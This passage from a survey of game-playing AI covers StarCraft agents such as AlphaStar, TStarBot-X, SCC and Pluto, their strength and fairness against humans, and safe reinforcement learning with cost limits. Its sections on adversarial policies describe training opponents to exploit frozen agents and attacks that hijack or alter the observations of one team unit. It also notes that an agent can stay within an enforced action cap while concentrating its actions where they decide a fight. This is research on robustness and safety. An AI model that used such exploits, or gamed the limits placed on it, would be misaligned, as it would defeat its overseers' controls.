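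Here $\pi_{\text{expert}}$ is the choice the rule prescribes. If the rule allows only one action, the penalty works like the loss in imitation training and falls as the agent gives that action a higher probability.

The third change penalized the main agent for straying from its own version of about 12 hours earlier, in addition to AlphaStar's penalty for straying from the imitation agent. The new penalty applied only to the first four minutes of a match.

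To compare these changes, the team ran four leagues for a week each on the full hardware. The new exploiters made the main agents noticeably stronger than those in the copied AlphaStar league. Adding the written rules helped slightly, while the moving restraint gave a large further gain. In the 57-day run, the team switched on the restraint after day 42, and progress visibly sped up. The relative importance of the three changes remains uncertain because one week is short for a league and repeating the long run with other settings would have cost too much.

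One of the improvements that needed the least computing came before any self-play. Human recordings contain long waits and many routine clicks, but few of the decisions that shape a strategy. When the team trained the imitation agent on fewer waits and routine clicks and more of these decisions, its win rate against the elite AI rose from 68 to 85 percent. Further training on 1,500 games by stronger players raised it to 90 percent.

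The finished agents won 35 of 36 games against four invited players. They beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. But unlike the final AlphaStar, the agents didn't have to move a camera to see details. The games against the Grandmasters are stronger evidence because both had experience with Zerg, while the two Masters normally play other races.

### SCC: one race, no written rules

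StarCraft Commander (SCC), from the Beijing company inspir.ai, plays Terran. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) criticize TStarBot-X for relying on hand-written rules and specially selected recordings. They kept AlphaStar's two stages, imitation and league training, but updated the agents with PPO and used several main agents for greater variety. They also report that a technique they call agent branching made training the main agents and main exploiters more efficient.

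The choice of PPO may not have mattered much, since the TStarBot-X team tried PPO in place of V-trace and found little difference over five days of training.

Much of SCC's saving in computing came from changes to its network. Wang and colleagues halved the width and height of the map layers from 128 to 64 points, which cut the size of each training sample by about half with almost no loss in performance. They also split the list of units into the agent's own, the enemy's and neutral units, so that the network could learn to treat each group differently.

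Their experiments with recorded games suggest that imitation needs less data than AlphaStar used. Networks trained on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games all reached a peak win rate slightly above 70 percent against the elite AI. The quality of the games made a larger difference than their number. Training on 17,173 games with an MMR above 5,300 raised the peak to about 85 percent.

This seems to contradict AlphaStar Unplugged, where training only on the best players lowered the win rate. But that restriction also removed almost 98 percent of the data, whereas Wang and colleagues compared sets of similar size. Training on their large dataset also began to help once they processed more games in each update. The final imitation agent trained first on all the games and then on 3,458 wins by strong players. It beat the elite AI in 97 percent of games.

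The table compares the three projects. Its steps per second are the steps the learner processes for one main agent, including repeats when a recording is reused.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | All three | Zerg | Terran |
| Recorded human games | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Weights in the full network | 139 million | 20 million | 49 million |
| Parallel matches | 16,000 per agent | 6,720 in total | 1,000 per agent |
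| Steps per second | about 50,000 | about 6,700 | about 800 |

Each SCC agent gathered about 30 years of play. Wang and colleagues compare this with 200 years for AlphaStar, but that figure appears to be for its preliminary version of January 2019. At DeepMind's published training speed, the final version would have gathered between 1,100 and 2,200 years, so the gap is probably larger than they suggest.

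SCC won every match in its tests. It played five games against each of several people, from Diamond to Grandmaster level, and then beat two top professionals 2–0 each at a live event. Like TStarBot-X, though, it played under conditions similar to those of the preliminary AlphaStar. Two games per professional are also too few to show whether either could have found a weakness with practice.

### Later leagues and the Dota 2 comparison

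Two more projects built on AlphaStar's league. DI-star, from the open-source group OpenDILab, limited the problem to Zerg against Zerg and released its code and trained agents. Its developers rate the best agent at Grandmaster level. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained ROA-Star with their goal-directed exploiters. They also had their agents estimate the opponent's strategy during the match to respond to it sooner. They report that ROA-Star is stronger than AlphaStar and used orders of magnitude less computing.

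In August 2017, OpenAI presented a bot for one-against-one matches in Dota 2, a battle game in which two teams of five heroes normally try to destroy each other's base. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned entirely through self-play, without imitating people. OpenAI Five extended this approach to the team game and beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. Its training took months and, according to figures collected in *TStarBot-X*, used 1,536 GPUs and 172,800 processor cores, more than three times as many cores as AlphaStar. OpenAI Five shows that an agent can reach professional level in a complex game without human recordings, but Dota 2 requires different skills from StarCraft II. Each side controls little more than five heroes and has no army to build, so a beginner has to get far fewer early decisions right to play a reasonable game.

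### What a small budget can buy

Individual developers have since trained agents for strategy games on ordinary hardware. MichalOp's *StarTrain* presents a StarCraft II bot, inspired by AlphaStar and developed as part of a bachelor's thesis, that can train on a single GPU. Stronger results have come from simpler games or narrower tasks.

Learning agents had long trailed scripted ones in the yearly microRTS competition. In 2023, Scott Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first agent trained with deep reinforcement learning to win it. Goodfriend trained a general policy first and then adapted copies of it to particular maps, which takes less computing than training each from scratch. The earlier Gym-µRTS agent had learned to win from one corner of one map, so handling several maps was a substantial step.

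The hierarchical agent that Bai and colleagues presented in June 2026 is even narrower: it handles only battles between small groups of marines. It combines learned decisions with scripts for clusters of units. The scripts may have improved how the marines fought, but standard methods already won nearly all of these battles, so the win rate could hardly rise.

Generals.io is the clearest case of a very strong player trained with modest computing. In this online game, players start with one crown on a grid, gather an army and try to capture the opponent's general under fog of war. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid report an agent that reached first place among more than 5,000 players on the one-against-one leaderboard. They trained it through self-play with a standard policy-gradient method, without imitation or a league.

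The project's own account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports a record of 199–70 against the top two human players, a win rate of 74 percent. The project reduced the computing it needed by using a new simulator that ran 10,000 times faster than the old one. The agent still trained for 260 billion steps, more than the roughly 190 billion that one AlphaStar learner processed, though a step in Generals.io is much simpler than one in StarCraft II.

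Simulation speed also seems to have mattered for the latest small-budget result, in Warcraft III, another Blizzard strategy game. On October 18, 2026, the Reddit user ToraxXx presented an agent that beat the game's "insane" AI in 90 percent of games. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that this opponent sees the whole map and receives twice the normal income. The agent trained on one desktop computer and worked from numbers such as unit positions and health instead of the screen image. ToraxXx named faster simulation as one reason the project had become practical.

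Training also adjusted the difficulty automatically, raising the built-in AI's income when the agent won more than about half its games and lowering it when the agent won fewer. This serves the same purpose as AlphaStar's choice of opponents.

Voss calls the method self-play, but the adjustable income belongs to the built-in AI, so the agent evidently trained against that opponent too. The 90 percent is therefore a score against a familiar opponent with a fixed way of playing. TStarBot1 reached a similar score in the same kind of test and then lost to people who recognized its rush. Voss contrasts the single desktop with the large clusters behind AlphaStar, but AlphaStar used those clusters to train against a league of opponents. The Warcraft III claim includes neither the number of test games nor any results against people.

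### Pluto: a trained network for Brood War

Pluto plays StarCraft: Brood War, the older game that scripted bots had dominated for years. The developer tscmoo released it in July 2026. That October, it appeared in news coverage of a benchmark in which language models write StarCraft bots. La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026), which compared such bots with those by expert human programmers, called Pluto "el bot de un humano" (a human's bot).

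That description is misleading. The project's own page, *Pluto*, states that a single neural network, trained by self-play reinforcement learning, controls both the economy and the fighting for all three races, with "no scripted play". A person created Pluto, just as people created AlphaStar, but the network learned how to play rather than following moves written out by a programmer, as a scripted bot does.

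The confusion probably arose from mixing up two bots, Stardust and Pluto. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) names Stardust as the top human-written bot and sets its score at 100. In the posts that La Nación quotes, McPheeters also calls Stardust "human written", but he calls Pluto "the best StarCraft bot in the world". The newspaper's claim that no AI had yet beaten a human's bot in Brood War can therefore be true only of bots that language models write. If McPheeters is right about Pluto, a trained network already plays better than the best scripted bot.

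One part of Pluto, the choice of opening, works outside the network. Before each game, Pluto picks from a list of named builds with a bandit algorithm, which favors options with good past results while still trying others. It keeps a separate record of wins and losses for each opponent. Older scripted bots such as Aiur learned between games in much the same way, but in Pluto the network then plays the match.

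Pluto needs an Nvidia graphics card with about 2.5 GB of free memory to run, though a fairly old card is enough. The network makes a decision every six frames, or about four times a second, and each decision takes about 15 milliseconds on a modern card. Pluto's page doesn't list the training hardware or any win rates. The release contains only compiled programs and the network's weights, so outsiders can measure how well Pluto plays but cannot repeat its training or check its developer's description of it.

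### Language models as players

A large language model can play StarCraft II without game-specific training, because the text it was trained on describes the game. It cannot easily process a map made of numbers or click on a point, so other software has to convert the game state into text and the model's replies into game actions.

TextStarCraft II, which Ma, Mi and colleagues released in 2023, turns the game state into a written report of resources, buildings, units and known enemies. A language model responds with commands such as training a worker, constructing a building or attacking, and scripts carry them out. Because calling the model for every moment of the game would be far too slow, the system condenses several reports into a summary, prompts the model to analyze the situation, and turns its response into a series of commands. Language models playing this way beat the built-in AI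 at level 5, "harder".

SC2Arena, a benchmark from 2025, covers all three races, whereas TextStarCraft II concentrated on Protoss, and it accepts lower-level orders. StarEvolve, the agent its developers built for it, has a planner that sets the strategy, an executor that turns the strategy into orders, and a verifier that checks those orders for mistakes. Unlike the first language-model players, StarEvolve learns from playing, by training further on the best of its own games.

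Scores from these systems are a poor guide to how the models would compare with AlphaStar, partly because the systems played a much easier opponent. In 2018, TStarBot1 beat level 5 in 99 percent of games but still lost most of its games against mid-level players. AlphaStar earned its rating against human opponents, who adapt, on the official ladder, where DeepMind tested it under conditions that professional players had approved.

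The systems also differ in how much they leave to scripts. AlphaStar chose which marines should attack and exactly where they should go, while a model in TextStarCraft II orders an attack and a script does the rest. The script therefore contributes to a win, by an amount that can vary between interfaces. Sun and colleagues tested their own scripts by letting an agent pick macro actions at random. It never won against level 2 or above, so the scripts alone were not enough at those levels. The same test on a language model's interface would show how much the model's decisions contribute.

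Response time can also distort the comparison. The StarCraft II interface can pause the game for as long as a slow model needs, but AlphaStar played humans in real time, so its reaction time counted against it.

The hardware figures also don't show which approach takes less computing overall. A developer can connect a language model to the game without training anything, but only because another company has already used a great deal of computing to train the model for general use. All of AlphaStar's computing went into StarCraft II.

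## How strong are the agents against humans and against opponents built to beat them?

An agent can be "strong" in at least three senses: it can beat the built-in AI, beat good human players, or hold up against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

| Claim about an agent $A$ | What it means |
|---|---|
| High average strength | $\mathbb{E}_{B \sim D}\,[P(A \text{ beats } B)]$ is high: $A$ usually wins against opponents $B$ drawn from some population $D$ |
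| Low exploitability | $\max_B P(B \text{ beats } A)$ is low: even the opponent best suited to beating $A$ rarely wins |
| Robustness to altered input | $\min_{\delta} P(A \text{ wins when it sees } o + \delta)$ is high: $A$ still wins if someone makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to its observations $o$ |

A ladder rating estimates an agent's average strength. The agent's exploitability is much harder to measure, because an exact figure would require testing it against every possible opponent. Each opponent tested gives only a lower bound, and a search that finds no weakness may have been too short.

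### The matches against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against professionals in private. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, dates the first match to December 12, 2018, when a preliminary version beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind announced both results in a live broadcast on January 24, 2019.

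All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO was at a disadvantage because he plays Zerg professionally, although DeepMind rated his Protoss play at Grandmaster level. MaNa's defeat is more impressive because he specializes in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

DeepMind used a different agent for each game, drawn from the best mixture of strategies in its league. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one relied on large numbers of Disruptors, while others massed Stalkers. What MaNa learned about his opponent in one game therefore helped him little in the next. The ten wins show that the mixture was very strong under the conditions of the matches, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a person could find a weakness in any one agent.

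### The game MaNa won

During the broadcast, MaNa played an eleventh agent, a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The prototype had trained for only seven days, but DeepMind rated it above 7,000 MMR on its internal leaderboard.

MaNa harassed the agent's base with a Warp Prism, a flying transport that can drop units and pick them up again. Each time it appeared, the agent turned its whole army to chase it, and the Warp Prism retreated into the fog of war. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that a single Phoenix, a Protoss fighter, could have shot it down. The agent followed it with three Oracles, which cannot hit flying units. Meanwhile, MaNa built Immortals, which are strong against the Stalkers he had seen the agent massing, and eventually overran the agent. He said afterwards that it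 had stuck too stubbornly to basic units.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the prototype couldn't cope with the camera, it had trained too little, or all the agents had flaws like this and MaNa needed a few games to find one. He leans towards the first two. The prototype seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also received only as much training as the agents that beat TLO, which lost 94 percent of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

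If the third explanation is right, though, the earlier 5–0 result is weaker evidence of the agents' strength than it appears. One game can't settle this, and DeepMind's David Silver said he couldn't tell which factor was responsible.

### Ninety games on the ladder

In July 2019, Blizzard and DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder against people who had agreed to take part. It used anonymous accounts and had no information about who its opponents were. Blizzard's matchmaking system picked the opponents and the maps.

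Vinyals and colleagues tested the agents at three stages. For each race, the imitation agent played 30 games, the agent after 27 days of league training played 60, and the final agent played another 30. The middle test ended early, while the ratings were still rising, because after 50 games people had worked out that they were playing the agents. DeepMind spread the final agents' games over several accounts to make the agents harder to recognize.

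This meant that the team couldn't use the running rating that Blizzard shows for each account. They instead calculated the MMR that best fitted the results, using Blizzard's own model of who wins:

$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the agent's rating, $r_i$ is the opponent's, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent has a 50 percent chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and an 84 percent chance if it is rated 568 points higher. The team checked the method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got a rating of 6,334, compared with the average of 6,336 reported by Blizzard.

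That check also offers a useful yardstick. The last column below applies the formula to a player with TLO's rating.

| Final agent | MMR | Expected win rate against a player rated 6,336 |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

All three agents ranked above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server. Fewer than 200 players would have ranked above them, but TLO's rating would have made him one of those players. The final AlphaStar was therefore probably a slight underdog against TLO, even though it had trained more than the preliminary version that beat him 5–0. The most likely reasons are that TLO was playing his weaker race in 2018 and that the later agents played under stricter limits.

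Thirty games is also a small sample. By the same formula, the margin of error for each race is at least 250 points in either direction, so the gap between Protoss and Terran could easily be due to chance.

AlphaStar's ratings don't support calling it superhuman. The AI researcher Jon Dodge told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game so soon. The ratings better fit the view of David Churchill, who helped to run the Brood War bot competitions and thought AlphaStar was not yet close to the level of a world champion.

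### Were the matches fair?

StarCraft rewards speed, so a program could win by acting faster and more precisely than any human, without making better decisions. DeepMind tried to rule this out by limiting how AlphaStar could act and what it could see, and made these limits stricter over time.

| | December 2018 | Live game, January 2019 | Ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | At most 50 in 5 seconds, 100 in 15, 160 in 30 and 300 in 60 | The same, as far as DeepMind has said | At most 22 in 5 seconds, not counting duplicates |
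| View | Full details of every visible unit on the map | About one screen at a time, with a movable camera | Movable camera, with few details about enemies outside it |
| Delay | 350 milliseconds on average from observation to action | No separate figure | About 110 milliseconds, plus an average wait of 370 between observations |

DeepMind argued in January 2019 that AlphaStar had won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than speed. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute in the ten games, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also shifted its attention around the map about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals, even though it could see everything at once. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the prototype with the camera was almost as strong as the agents without one.

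Critics replied that the averages don't show when a player acts fastest or how useful those actions are. Many of the actions counted in a human's APM do nothing. Korzekwa analyzed the second game against MaNa and found that MaNa's fastest five seconds, at 615 APM, came early on, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar peaked at only 495 APM, but it did so in the fight that probably decided the game, and nearly all its actions were precise orders to individual units.

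Korzekwa examined 15 more games between professionals to see how fast people act in combat. The players' five-second peaks often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but were usually between 200 and 350 in combat. After excluding useless clicks and orders to buildings, he found no clear case of a human exceeding 450 in combat. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times and over 500 six times. He concluded that its speed gave it a large enough advantage to substantially affect the match. He says he is not an expert on the game, and he had to judge by eye which actions were part of a fight.

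Other critics cited much higher numbers. *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* summarizes an analysis in which Aleksi Pietikäinen claims that AlphaStar kept up more than 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time. That exceeds a cap of 50 actions in five seconds, or 600 APM, but the game's own counter can record a single order as several actions. DeepMind later explained that one action by the ladder version, made up of a selection, an ability and a target, could count as up to three. APM figures from different counters are therefore not comparable, and some of the argument was about how actions were counted.

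Pietikäinen also suggested a cause, which Boing Boing reported. In this account, AlphaStar had picked up useless clicking from the human games it learned from. DeepMind then had to set the caps high enough to allow these clicks, and the agent learned to use the extra actions in fights. DeepMind said only that it had based the caps on human statistics. The theory is plausible but hard to test from outside the company.

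Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind updated its announcement to explain that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's APM. It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. MaNa thought AlphaStar had won because of its mechanics, meaning its control of units, and the critics seem to have been right on this point. But speed cannot be the whole explanation, since older scripted bots were far faster than AlphaStar and never came close to beating a professional.

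The ladder version answered most of the objection. Its cap of 22 actions in five seconds is less than half the earlier one, and camera movements count towards it. Vinyals and colleagues compared its APM with that of its human opponents:

| Race | AlphaStar: average | AlphaStar: 99.9th percentile | AlphaStar: maximum | Humans: average | Humans: 99.9th percentile | Humans: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
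| Terran | 200 | 554 | 755 | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 537 | 621 | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

This table has the same weakness as DeepMind's first defense, because a person can reach thousands of APM by holding down a key. Korzekwa provides better evidence from ladder games in which players believed they had met AlphaStar. Its APM never exceeded 380 in those games and its peaks came outside combat, so it was no longer faster in a fight than the professionals he had studied. He examined these games less closely than the earlier ones.

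Speed also mattered less than one might expect in DeepMind's small-scale training runs. Halving the number of actions allowed lowered the agent's Elo rating by only 4 points, from 1,540 to 1,536, and allowing a quarter of the original number lowered the rating to 1,419. The camera had a clearer effect. Imitation agents won 96 percent of their games against the elite built-in AI without the camera and 87 percent with it.

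Some differences from human play remained. AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map, and it received facts that a person has to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. Its aim was more accurate than a human's outside the camera view but less accurate inside it because it had to choose targets from a fixed grid. TLO judged the ladder version to be fair and said that it sometimes missed things when multitasking. He was not a neutral judge, since he had advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper, but he was also one of the few professional players who had played against the program.

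### Limits that an agent cannot break

A monitoring layer between AlphaStar's network and the game enforces the cap on its actions, so AlphaStar never had to learn to stay under it. In the 2018 version, for example, any order over the limit had no effect. The cap therefore holds in every game, including the first game of training and games against opponents unlike any the agent has played.

Penalizing an agent for an event during training makes the event less likely but doesn't rule it out. How well the agent avoids the event depends on what it has learned, which may not carry over to new situations.

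However, the guarantee covers only what the programmers chose to count. The agents of December 2018 stayed within their caps and still produced the bursts that people objected to. An agent capped at 50 actions in five seconds can save most of them for the two seconds that decide a battle. A careless click and a perfectly aimed one also count the same toward the cap.

Many limits can't be enforced by filtering an agent's orders. A filter can count orders before they reach the game, but it can't keep a marine from dying, because that also depends on what the enemy does.

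### Opponents trained to beat one agent

Vinyals and colleagues state that the ladder test was not meant to measure exploitability. People could not study the agent and come back with a plan, because it played on anonymous accounts against random opponents. TStarBot1's record shows why that matters, since it lost consistently once a human had figured out its early rush.

AlphaStar also showed signs of weaknesses that a determined opponent could have exploited. Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar accounts that trapped themselves in their own base with badly placed buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks, and kept using tactics that were plainly failing. The professional Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha noted that AlphaStar lost one game to an odd army consisting only of aircraft. MaNa, quoted by DeepMind in October 2019, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.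 These reports are anecdotal, and an agent can have visible weaknesses and still be hard to beat.

A more systematic test is to freeze the agent and train a new one whose only aim is to beat it. The frozen agent, usually called the victim, becomes part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning is enough:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha \text{ beats } \pi_{\text{victim}})$$

The adversary $\alpha$ doesn't have to play well in general. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) showed this in games between simulated bodies, such as a kicker trying to score against a goalkeeper. In two of these games, the adversary won without ever standing up, by lying in positions that led the victim to make bad moves. Against two victims, however, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did.

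*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary to get a very strong program for the board game Go to end the game while the program was behind. The adversary won 247 of 250 games when the program played from its network alone, without looking ahead. After the researchers added a hand-written rule to prevent this mistake, the adversary lost all of its next 1,600 games. But another adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different way to win.

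The first of these adversaries was a weak Go player. According to *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which extends such attacks to teams with a limited view, adversaries of this kind lose to ordinary Go enthusiasts. A rating on a single scale therefore cannot show both that the program was superhuman on average and that an opponent amateurs could beat would defeat it almost every time.

*SUB-PLAY* traces the problem to self-play, which trains an agent on the situations its own copies create. Playing a Nash equilibrium strategy would protect an agent in two-player games like these. With many competing agents, however, even approximating an equilibrium belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution.

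Agents may hold up better against such attacks in StarCraft II, because AlphaStar, unlike the Go program, trained against exploiters. Fog of war should also help, since most earlier attacks assumed that the adversary could see everything.

At the published training speed, a main exploiter trained for at most about 22 hours before DeepMind reset it. An attacker with a finished copy of AlphaStar could train an exploiter for as long as they wanted, against an agent that was no longer learning to defend itself. Vinyals and colleagues do not report training a new exploiter against frozen copies of the final agents. Their results support the claim that these agents were strong on average but don't show how exploitable they were.

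Repeated games against the same people would be a partial substitute. The Generals.io agent is better tested in this way because it played its long series of games against the same two top players. Among team benchmarks, SLICR's frozen enemy teams come closest, but they test more broadly whether a team can handle unfamiliar strategies, rather than whether one particular team has a fatal weakness.

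### When one unit in a team goes wrong

Because the agents in a SMAC team depend on one another, an attacker can also attack the team by interfering with a single friendly unit, rather than by playing the enemy. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examined two such attacks, in which the attacker either controls the unit's actions directly or alters what it observes so that it chooses badly.

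When a simple attack made the unit always take the action that QMIX rates lowest, the unit left the battle and hid, so it outlived the rest of its team. Adversaries that had learned to do damage instead kept the unit away until its team was nearly beaten, then sent it towards the enemy to die as well. Sometimes the unit drew teammates away with it. Altering only the unit's observations produced much the same behavior. The unit occasionally made a choice that didn't suit the attacker, but the attack soon steered it back to the behavior the attacker wanted.

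In 2019 tests on ordinary SMAC maps, QMIX won almost every battle on 3s5z, where the two armies are equal, and almost none on the map that adds one enemy zealot. The comparison is rough because a separate team was trained for each map, but it suggests that removing one unit from an evenly matched team can turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss. A unit that leads others away would do more harm than a missing one.

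QMIX has no obvious defense against this. It doesn't use its mixing network during battle, so nothing compares one unit's choice with what the others are doing. The units have also trained only with teammates that were trying to win.

The simple attack also shows why win rate and losses need separate measures. The unit that hid survived, so a count of its own injuries would have rated the attack as harmless. (Attackers can also aim at a safety cost directly instead of at the win rate.)

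This experiment dates from 2020 and used QMIX, so it doesn't show how vulnerable current methods are. It is also relevant to the later finding that teams can win some SMAC battles without seeing anything, because if changing a unit's observations changes what it does, the unit was using them. A team that had memorized its moves would ignore its observations, so it would be perfectly robust to altered input but helpless against an enemy that did something new.

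## What can safe play mean in a war game?

A StarCraft match ends when one player has no buildings left, so a safety rule for the game can't forbid all destruction. Anyone who wants an agent to play safely has to decide what counts as harm.

General definitions of safety are of limited help. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several. Under one, an agent is safe if it never reaches a state that people have labeled unsafe, but this doesn't specify which states they should label. Another requires that the agent can get from any state it visits to any other, so that all its mistakes are reversible. In SMAC, dead units stay dead, so a team would break this rule by losing a marine or killing an enemy, and could not win without breaking it.

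Researchers usually leave the reward as it is and count harm as a separate cost.

### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c_t$ and a cost limit $d$ to ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t\right] \leq d$$

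Here $H$ is the length of an episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes. If each allied unit lost adds 1 to the cost and $d$ is 2, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while losing at most two units per battle on average.

A designer can set a limit on the number of losses, and training then searches for a penalty that keeps losses within it. If the designer instead subtracts a fixed penalty for each loss from the reward, they have to guess which penalty will lead to an acceptable number of losses.

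*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) discounts later rewards but not the later costs that count toward its limit, whereas Gu and colleagues' general definition discounts both. If costs were discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, a marine that died at step 60 would count only 55 percent as much as one that died at the start, so a team could lower its cost by dying later.

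For a team, Shmueli and Shperberg add costs to the Dec-POMDP, the model of SMAC battles in which each agent sees only part of the state. Each of the $N$ agents has its own cost $c_t^i$, and the team cost is the mean:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_t^i$$

The meaning of a limit depends on which deaths count toward each agent's cost. If only a marine's own death counts toward its cost, a team of eight that loses every marine has an average cost of 8/8 = 1, and a limit of 2 has no effect. In their StarCraft tests, Shmueli and Shperberg count every loss toward every agent's cost, so the team cost is the number of units lost.

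A designer can also set a separate limit for each agent, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a benchmark for simulated robots. If each of eight marines may die in at most a quarter of battles, the team loses no more than two per battle on average. Unlike a team limit, separate limits also prevent the team from sacrificing the same marine every time.

A shared cost doesn't show which agents need to change their behavior. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying a load past an obstacle. One has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If training assigns equal blame to all three for a collision, their corrections conflict and the robots get stuck.

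### Turning the limit into a price

The standard way to train under a limit is to put a price on cost. This price is the Lagrange multiplier $\beta$, and the resulting objective is the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \beta) = J_R(\pi) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \beta \geq 0$$

To see how this expresses the limit, take a fixed policy and choose the $\beta$ that makes $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy's average cost is within the limit, the term in brackets is zero or negative. The smallest value then comes from $\beta = 0$, which leaves just the reward $J_R$. If the average cost is over the limit, raising $\beta$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without end. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

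$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\beta \geq 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi, \beta)$$

Training alternates between the two parts. While $\beta$ is fixed, $\beta d$ is constant, so the policy learns to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times cost. An actor-critic method estimates one advantage for reward and one for cost, and combines them into $A^R - \beta A^C$.

To update the price, training uses the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\beta$, which is $-(J_C - d)$. A small step that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ is then

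$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \beta + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $C$ is the cost of the latest episode, which stands in for the average. Suppose $d$ is 2, $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.50. A battle with five losses raises the price to 0.53, and a battle without losses then lowers it to 0.51. The price settles only if losses average exactly two, or if it has dropped to zero and losses average two or fewer.

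The update also limits how far the average cost can exceed $d$. Each update changes $\beta$ by at least $\eta(C - d)$, so adding up $K$ updates and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d)\ \leq\ \frac{\beta_K - \beta_0}{\eta K}$$

If the penalty weight rises from 0 to 1 over 1,000 battles with a step size of 0.01, losses exceed the limit by at most 0.1 per battle on average. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a version of this bound for their method and point out that it doesn't cap the number of episodes that exceed the limit. The bound is also weak if the penalty weight keeps rising steadily.

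A price can also fail to find the best policy within the limit. Suppose a team can play in three ways:

| Style of play | Reward | Average losses | Value at $\beta$ = 1 | Value at $\beta$ = 1.25 | Value at $\beta$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Bold | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With a limit of two losses, moderate play is the best of the three, but no penalty on losses would make it score highest. A single controller could do even better by tossing a coin before each battle to choose between bold and cautious play, which gives an average reward of 7.5 with two losses. Agents that act separately may not be able to share a coin toss. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that, for teams, the best policy under the best penalty can be worse than the best policy within the limit.

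Constrained policy optimization is an alternative to learning a penalty weight. It tries to enforce the limit in every update while keeping the new policy close to the old one. MACPO extends this method to teams of agents, while MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a learned penalty weight to multi-agent PPO.

### What could count as harm

All of this works for any cost. The table lists six kinds of harm that a designer could choose to limit.

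| Harm | What the designer measures | Tried in StarCraft? |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | Allied units lost | Yes |
| Crowding | Pairs of allied units too close together | Yes |
| Forbidden areas or targets | Entering a zone or hitting a protected unit | Not checked |
| Very bad outcomes | The average result in the worst battles | Yes, but for reward rather than harm |
| Breaking a rule in plain language | A language model's judgment | Not checked |
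| Breaking a rule in temporal logic | The largest shortfall from the rule | Not checked |

"Not checked" marks ideas from robotics and other games that researchers may also have tried in StarCraft. We also did not check whether studies that use StarCraft II as a military simulator score compliance with rules of engagement, the orders on whom soldiers may attack and when.

The most direct way to define safe play is to count casualties. Shmueli and Shperberg did this in SMAC. They describe their casualty cost as "constructed, not standard", so results that use it are not comparable with ordinary SMAC scores.

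They also tested a cost for crowding, which adds 1 at each step for every pair of moving allied units closer than a fixed distance. Eight marines form 28 pairs, so this cost can build up quickly, but it stops growing as soon as they spread out, whereas a death happens once and is final. Crowding is a concern for drones because they can collide, but it isn't harmful in itself for marines and can help them attack the same target.

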